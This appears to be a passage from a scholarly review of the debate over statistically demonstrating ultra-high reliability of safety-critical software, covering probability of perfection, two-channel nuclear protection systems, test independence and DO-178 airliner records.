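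Littlewood and Strigini's recommendation is closer to Butler and Finelli's first option, though it need not mean accepting more accidents. Designers can arrange the larger system so that it depends less on its software. Under draft guidance for the British nuclear industry, for example, no one could assume a probability of failure on demand lower than 10^-4 for safety-critical software. A plant that needs more protection must also have separate safety mechanisms. Testing can support this limit, since about 46,000 demands without a failure give 99 per cent confidence in it. Littlewood and Strigini also advise putting safety functions in simple, separate subsystems, and they note that plans to combine an aircraft's software in a few large computers did the opposite.

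This works best where a second mechanism can take over. It does less for fly-by-wire control, which must work throughout the flight. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such systems bring new benefits, including some protection against pilot error, and that people will usually want to build them. They ask that the risk analysis assume only the modest dependability that can be demonstrated.

### Giving proof a number

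The 1993 papers did not connect proof, which aims to show that a program has no faults, with safety requirements, which are stated as probabilities. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, credits Littlewood with the idea, from 2000, of connecting them by asking how probable it is that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it is used. Perfection requires more than meeting a specification, because a program that follows a wrong specification can still cause an accident.

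The reasoning takes one step. The probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand is

P(failure) = P(failure if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(failure if imperfect) × P(imperfect).

The first product is zero, since a perfect program never fails. In the second, the probability of failure if imperfect is at most one. Therefore

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect).

Rushby uses this idea to make sense of DO-178B, which in its final form sets 57 objectives for software whose failure would be major, 65 where it would be hazardous and 66 where it would be catastrophic. The corresponding maximum failure rates for the aircraft's systems are roughly 10^-5, 10^-7 and 10^-9 per hour. It is easier to believe that each added check makes it somewhat more likely that the program has no dangerous faults at all than that one more objective makes it a hundred times more reliable.

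For a single program the bound on its own is weak, because a failure probability of 10^-9 would require near-certainty of perfection. The idea is more useful over a long period. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the probability of surviving n demands as

P(perfect) + P(imperfect) × (1 − f)^n,

where f is the probability that an imperfect program fails on one demand. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. A 90 per cent probability of perfection therefore gives at least a 90 per cent chance of no failure over any period, about the same as a rate of 10^-9 per hour gives a fleet that flies 10^8 hours. The gamma prior of 1993 could not produce this result, because it gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero.

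The remaining 10 per cent could still contain a very dangerous program. Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators in effect deal with this in stages. Flight tests justify enough confidence for the first six months with a few aircraft, and that experience then supports the next six months with a larger fleet. The method relies on early passenger flights for some of its evidence.

A probability of perfection also makes it possible to multiply small numbers again, in one kind of system. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, start from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim perfection. The secondary channel is hard-wired and far simpler. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails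 on a demand and pB the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The system then fails with probability at most

pA × pB.

The multiplication is valid here because perfection is a property of the whole channel and does not vary from one demand to the next. If the complex channel fails, the demand was probably hard, but a perfect channel handles hard demands too. The failure therefore does not change the probability that the simple channel is perfect, given known values of pA and pB.

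But assessors do not know pA and pB, and their doubts about the two may be linked. A mistaken safety requirement, for example, could defeat both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore include a separate probability C that both fail for a common reason, and the bound becomes approximately C + pA × pB. With 10^-5 for C, 10^-3 for the complex channel and 10^-2 for imperfection in the simple one, the bound is 2 × 10^-5. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* uses 10^-3 for both channels and gets 1.1 × 10^-5. Reducing the simple channel's probability of imperfection tenfold cuts the total by less than half, because C then accounts for most of it.

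Common causes of failure do occur in practice. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. A faulty computer generated the right commands for the fuel pumps but could not send them. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy.

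The probability of imperfection is also hard to estimate. Rushby breaks it down for a program with a formal proof, suggesting about 10^-4 for mistakes in the formal description, a similar figure for gaps in the analysis, and 10^-5 or less for a fault in the proof-checking software. These figures are an expert's judgements, and the largest of them relate to the difficulty that Littlewood and Strigini had thought most basic. Littlewood and Rushby say that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

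Later work has tried to require less of the assessor. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, co-written by Strigini, looks for cautious ways to claim that a program is probably perfect. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the two-channel result to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect". In 2014 Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of a hundred programs that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a particular kind of mistake. They also proposed counting the programs in service that have never failed in that way. Such a count has the same limit as a company's record, since 98 programs out of 98 would have to be perfect to justify 99 per cent confidence in the next. A program that has not failed yet may also still be imperfect.

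## How the two papers became standard citations, and the objections to them

In 1997, Littlewood and Wright worked out how much more testing a program needs after a failure. They cited Littlewood and Strigini for the technical point that a Bayesian calculation gives much the same answer as a frequentist one, but they did not cite Butler and Finelli. By 2015, Ladkin and Littlewood were calling the two papers "canonical" and citing them together for several claims, including that statistics alone rarely justifies enough confidence in safety software. They also cited them for the claim that testing alone runs into serious obstacles at all but the lowest of the four safety levels in IEC 61508, an industrial standard for electronic safety systems.

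### Who cites which paper for what

The pairing is at least ten years older than that. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, described a single result that one pair of authors had reached by Bayesian calculations and the other by frequentist ones, and complained that it was still not generally known. Ladkin then applied Littlewood and Strigini's point about prior belief to programs that must fail less than once in a million hours. Ladkin thought nobody could have enough confidence in one before testing, because the best developers Ladkin knew of still left about one fault in every 25,000 lines. (That step is weaker than it looks, since a program can contain several faults and still fail extremely rarely.)

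Engineers only partly divide the two papers by citing Butler and Finelli for the number and Littlewood and Strigini for the argument. In 2009, Rushby cited Butler and Finelli alone for the figure of 114,000 years of testing, but cited both papers for the level of reliability that tests can measure. Daniels and Tudor, critics of the statistical approach who work for two British companies, one of which sells verification tools, divide the papers more clearly in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). They cite Butler and Finelli for the very large number of operating hours that a significant result requires, alongside Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report on how many miles a self-driving car would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability. For the wider argument they quote Littlewood and Strigini, who wrote that nobody would know a design had reached its goal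 until after "a very great deal of operational use".

Other citations do not fit the pattern. Littlewood and Wright cited Littlewood and Strigini for a calculation, and Ladkin and Littlewood cite them for the mathematics of failure-free testing. The pattern is at most a tendency, and the evidence for it comes mostly from one group of collaborators. Rushby and Ladkin have both written papers with Littlewood, and only Daniels and Tudor are outside the group.

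Not everyone treats the papers as canonical. In February 2025 Derek Jones, writing to a mailing list on system safety, called Littlewood and Strigini's article a position paper supported by "back of the envelope calculations". Ladkin (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, answered that the calculations are precise. Both descriptions are partly true, because the formulas are exact, but the prior beliefs in the examples are illustrations and the failure data in the article's main table come from a single system.

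### Readings that Littlewood and Strigini reject

Many authors, including sympathetic ones, cited the 1993 article by Littlewood and Strigini as if it had set a numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, often a probability of failure on demand of 10^-4 or 10^-5. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini objected that they "did not say anything like this". They had shown how much failure-free operation would support a given claim at a given level of confidence, and had left readers to judge whether that much was feasible. They wrote that this depends on the system. A nuclear protection system may be a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control involves a huge network of interacting programs.

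Ladkin's 2005 article is an example of what they meant. He refers to a "hard mathematical limit" and concludes that the best statistical testing will find only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours. Rushby makes a milder claim, that measurement is feasible "down to about" 10^-4. That figure may come partly from the draft British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini discussed with approval in 1993. The guidance did set a floor of 10^-4, but only for the nuclear industry.

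No single figure for the limit of testing can be right, because the limit depends on the tester's budget. To support a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour with 95 per cent confidence, a program needs about 300,000 hours without a failure. One copy would take 34 years to accumulate them, and a thousand copies would take less than two weeks. For the airliner requirement of 10^-9 per hour, the same thousand copies would need about 340 years, so a bigger budget does not bring that requirement within reach of ordinary testing.

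Meanwhile, some requirements have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that Sizewell B's protection system needed a probability of failure on demand of 10^-7, and that the one for the EPR, a newer reactor type proposed for Britain, needed 10^-9.

They were more troubled by people who used their argument to defend the status quo. These people argued that because nobody can demonstrate a 10^-9 failure rate statistically, it was right to certify programs under DO-178B, the airborne software standard, without statistical evidence. But the failure of one kind of evidence does not make another kind sufficient, and they had plainly called the existing method insufficient in the 1993 article.

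Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respected shared their dissatisfaction with current certification, but wanted better development practices and no probabilities, which they considered a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini answered that these practitioners and the defenders of DO-178B cannot settle their own disagreement without asking which practices make accidents rarer, which is a question about probability. If the calculation shows little ground for confidence in a new aircraft, they regard this as "a benefit, not a defect" of the method. They added that if they were rewriting the article, they would put more weight on confidence, meaning how sure the assessor is that the assumptions and the evidence are sound.

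### Programs that remember

Daniels and Tudor reopened the dispute in January 2022. They worried that industry was lobbying to put off-the-shelf and open-source programs into aircraft on the basis of past service. The standards also gave conflicting advice. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, offers no guidance on reliability models because the available ones did not give trustworthy results.

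They object to treating a program's runs as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials in which each trial has the same probability of failure whatever happened before. They point out that most programs keep information from one run to the next. Suppose that a program adds one to a counter each time it runs, and that the counter can go no higher than 65,535. The program works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. After watching all those successes, an assessor using the usual rule would have been 99 per cent confident that the program fails on fewer than about one run in 14,000.

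The environment also changes, as in Daniels and Tudor's second example, where a program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

Both examples are consistent with the conclusion of the 1993 papers, because in each the statistics make the program look better than it is. If Daniels and Tudor are right, ultra-high reliability is even harder to demonstrate than Butler and Finelli calculated. Daniels and Tudor also say that such models cannot in general demonstrate it. The dispute is over whether statistics can support more modest claims.

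Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied in July that the examples violate the assumptions of the model they are meant to refute. Each trial must have a defined starting state, an input and an outcome, and the outcome must not depend on earlier trials. If the tester resets the memory before each trial, this condition is met and the counter never reaches its limit. In the leap-year example, the date is an input, but the test included no leap day, and a test does not justify confidence about inputs it left out.

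The leap-year case is less damaging than it seems for one copy of the program, but more damaging for many. After 35,040 hours without a failure, the usual rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the program fails less than once in about 11,700 hours. This is true, since it fails about once in 35,000 hours. But if a thousand copies had run side by side over the same four years, the rule would have supported a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the real one, and all the copies would then have failed on the same day. Butler and Finelli's test durations depend on the assumption that ten copies gather experience ten times as fast as one, which holds only if the copies meet different circumstances.

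Ladkin grants that engineers cannot simply look up the required hours in the IEC 61508 table and apply them to their software, and that a program may depend on inputs its designers do not know about. One such program stopped working when its assessors jammed satellite navigation signals.

Ladkin and Littlewood had already suggested a remedy for programs that need a memory. A controller that watches for a rapid rise in temperature, for example, has to remember earlier readings. If the controller returns to a known state at the end of each cycle, the assessor can treat the sequence of readings in a cycle as one input and count each cycle as a separate trial. Many nuclear protection systems work like this. The remedy is of little use for an operating system that runs for months, because a single trial lasts from start-up to shutdown and its input is everything that arrived in between. To rely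 on past service, the assessor would have to show that the same input sequences will occur in future with the same frequencies, and Ladkin and Littlewood call it a mystery how anyone could do so.

An assessor can also admit to being unsure whether the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two unknowns. One is x, the probability of failure on demand, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. The chance of n successes in a row is

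(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1).

When λ equals x, the trials are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − x)^n. When λ equals 1, the trials either all succeed or all fail, and the chance of n successes is 1 − x however large n is. A program that fails on an average of one demand in 5,000 would then have a probability of 0.9998 of passing a million tests.

Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who wants a probability of failure below 10^-4 and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that failures cluster in this way. They then assume the worst case consistent with those beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence at first rises almost as it would under independence, then levels off and falls towards zero.

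The decline, though surprising, occurs because a long enough run of successes makes it more plausible that something is wrong with the testing, for example that all the cases are easy or that the checker is missing failures. Under independence, even a good program fails eventually. One with a failure probability of 10^-5 has only about one chance in 22,000 of passing a million tests. Preliminary results suggest that the effect is much weaker if the assessor allows some probability that the program has no faults.

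Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a longer study that also covers self-driving cars, find that assuming tests are independent is sometimes still cautious enough. They also find that an assessor who begins with too little confidence will end with even less, even though every test succeeded. This goes further than Littlewood and Strigini's point that a short test convinces only those who already believed the software was reliable. Daniels and Tudor are therefore right that independence needs justifying, but an assessor who doubts it can include that doubt in the calculation instead of abandoning statistics.

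### Thirty years of airliner service

Daniels and Tudor also object to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 judgment that the approach in the DO-178 standards fell far short of the assurance needed. They reply that airlines have since built up nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor. In 2021 there were 27,012 commercial jets in service, and nobody had attributed the loss of one on a passenger flight to software that was developed to these standards and failed to implement its requirements. They conclude that meeting the standards has been sufficient.

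Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agree that the record is "extraordinarily impressive" and that some systems may have achieved ultra-high reliability. But the evidence came after massive use, which the 1993 article had allowed for, whereas Daniels and Tudor promise evidence before a program enters service. Littlewood and Strigini add that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument, made "in a rather hand-waving manner". Daniels and Tudor rely on service history as evidence for a standard, although they distrust it as evidence for a product.

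The argument can be put in numbers. In a similar calculation, Rushby assumes that an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year. At that rate, 27,012 jets would accumulate 2.4 × 10^9 hours in 30 years. The true figure must be lower, since the fleet used to be smaller and many aircraft flew with older software. But even if only a tenth of those hours count, with no losses they would give 95 per cent confidence that such coding failures destroy fewer than about one aircraft in 80 million flying hours, averaged over all types. The usual allowance for all of an aircraft's systems together is one loss in ten million flying hours. Daniels and Tudor therefore have good evidence about the average certified aircraft.

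In a message in the 2015 mailing-list thread *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, the writer estimates from Boeing's accident statistics that the critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 have demonstrated a failure rate of about 10^-8 per hour, after hundreds of millions of hours. The writer asks whether a new aircraft could be shown to be better than this before certification, answers "Probably not", and refers readers to both 1993 papers.

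Littlewood and Strigini want to know how likely it is that following the standard will again produce the required reliability in an aircraft type that has not yet flown. Their 1993 formula gives a rough estimate. If 30 earlier types had all succeeded, the chance that the next would too is 31/32, leaving about a 3 per cent chance that it would not. They expect any such estimate to still imply too high a risk of catastrophe over the type's life, but they think testing and early service could reduce that risk.

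The record also depends on a narrow definition of failure, as Daniels and Tudor's own examples show. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in October 2018 and March 2019, the software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements led it to push the nose fully down after a single sensor failed. In Warsaw in 1993, an A320 ran off the end of the runway partly because its software held back the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main wheel struts registered the aircraft's weight. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the main weakness is in the requirements. Rushby had written in 2009 that wrong requirements seemed to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

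Design faults include mistakes in the specification, so the 737 MAX crashes were software failures for the purposes of the 1993 arguments. DO-178B may well have been sufficient for writing code that matches its requirements, but that was not enough to keep the passengers safe. The good record of other aircraft did not reveal the problem with the 737 MAX. Statistical testing might not have revealed it either, because testers would have had to include the sensor failure and judge the result by whether the aircraft stayed safe. If they had compared the output with the requirements, the software would have passed.

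Daniels and Tudor propose making more use of formal methods, which check software and its requirements mathematically. They describe a 2018 trial in which three people, each using a different process, looked for 48 errors planted in automotive designs, and all three found all 48. A formal tool made by Tudor's company also found an error that nobody had planted, and it was mostly 60 to 80 per cent faster. The trial is good evidence that the tool saves time, but it does not show how often a program that passes such a check will fail in service. Requirements can also be complete and consistent but still unsafe.

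Giving up statistics would also cause problems for ordinary industrial equipment. Ladkin describes a company whose sensors have run for decades without a software failure. Its programs are older than IEC 61508, so under a strict reading of the standard the company should rewrite them before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application, even though the new software would have no operating record.

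The two sides largely agree that better records are needed. Jones (2022, *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*), in a message to the same mailing list, defended Daniels and Tudor's criticism of the statistics, dismissed their enthusiasm for formal methods as "hocus pocus", and said that practical progress depends on having a decent amount of real-world data. Littlewood and Strigini had made a similar complaint in 2011, writing that formal methods had improved but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.
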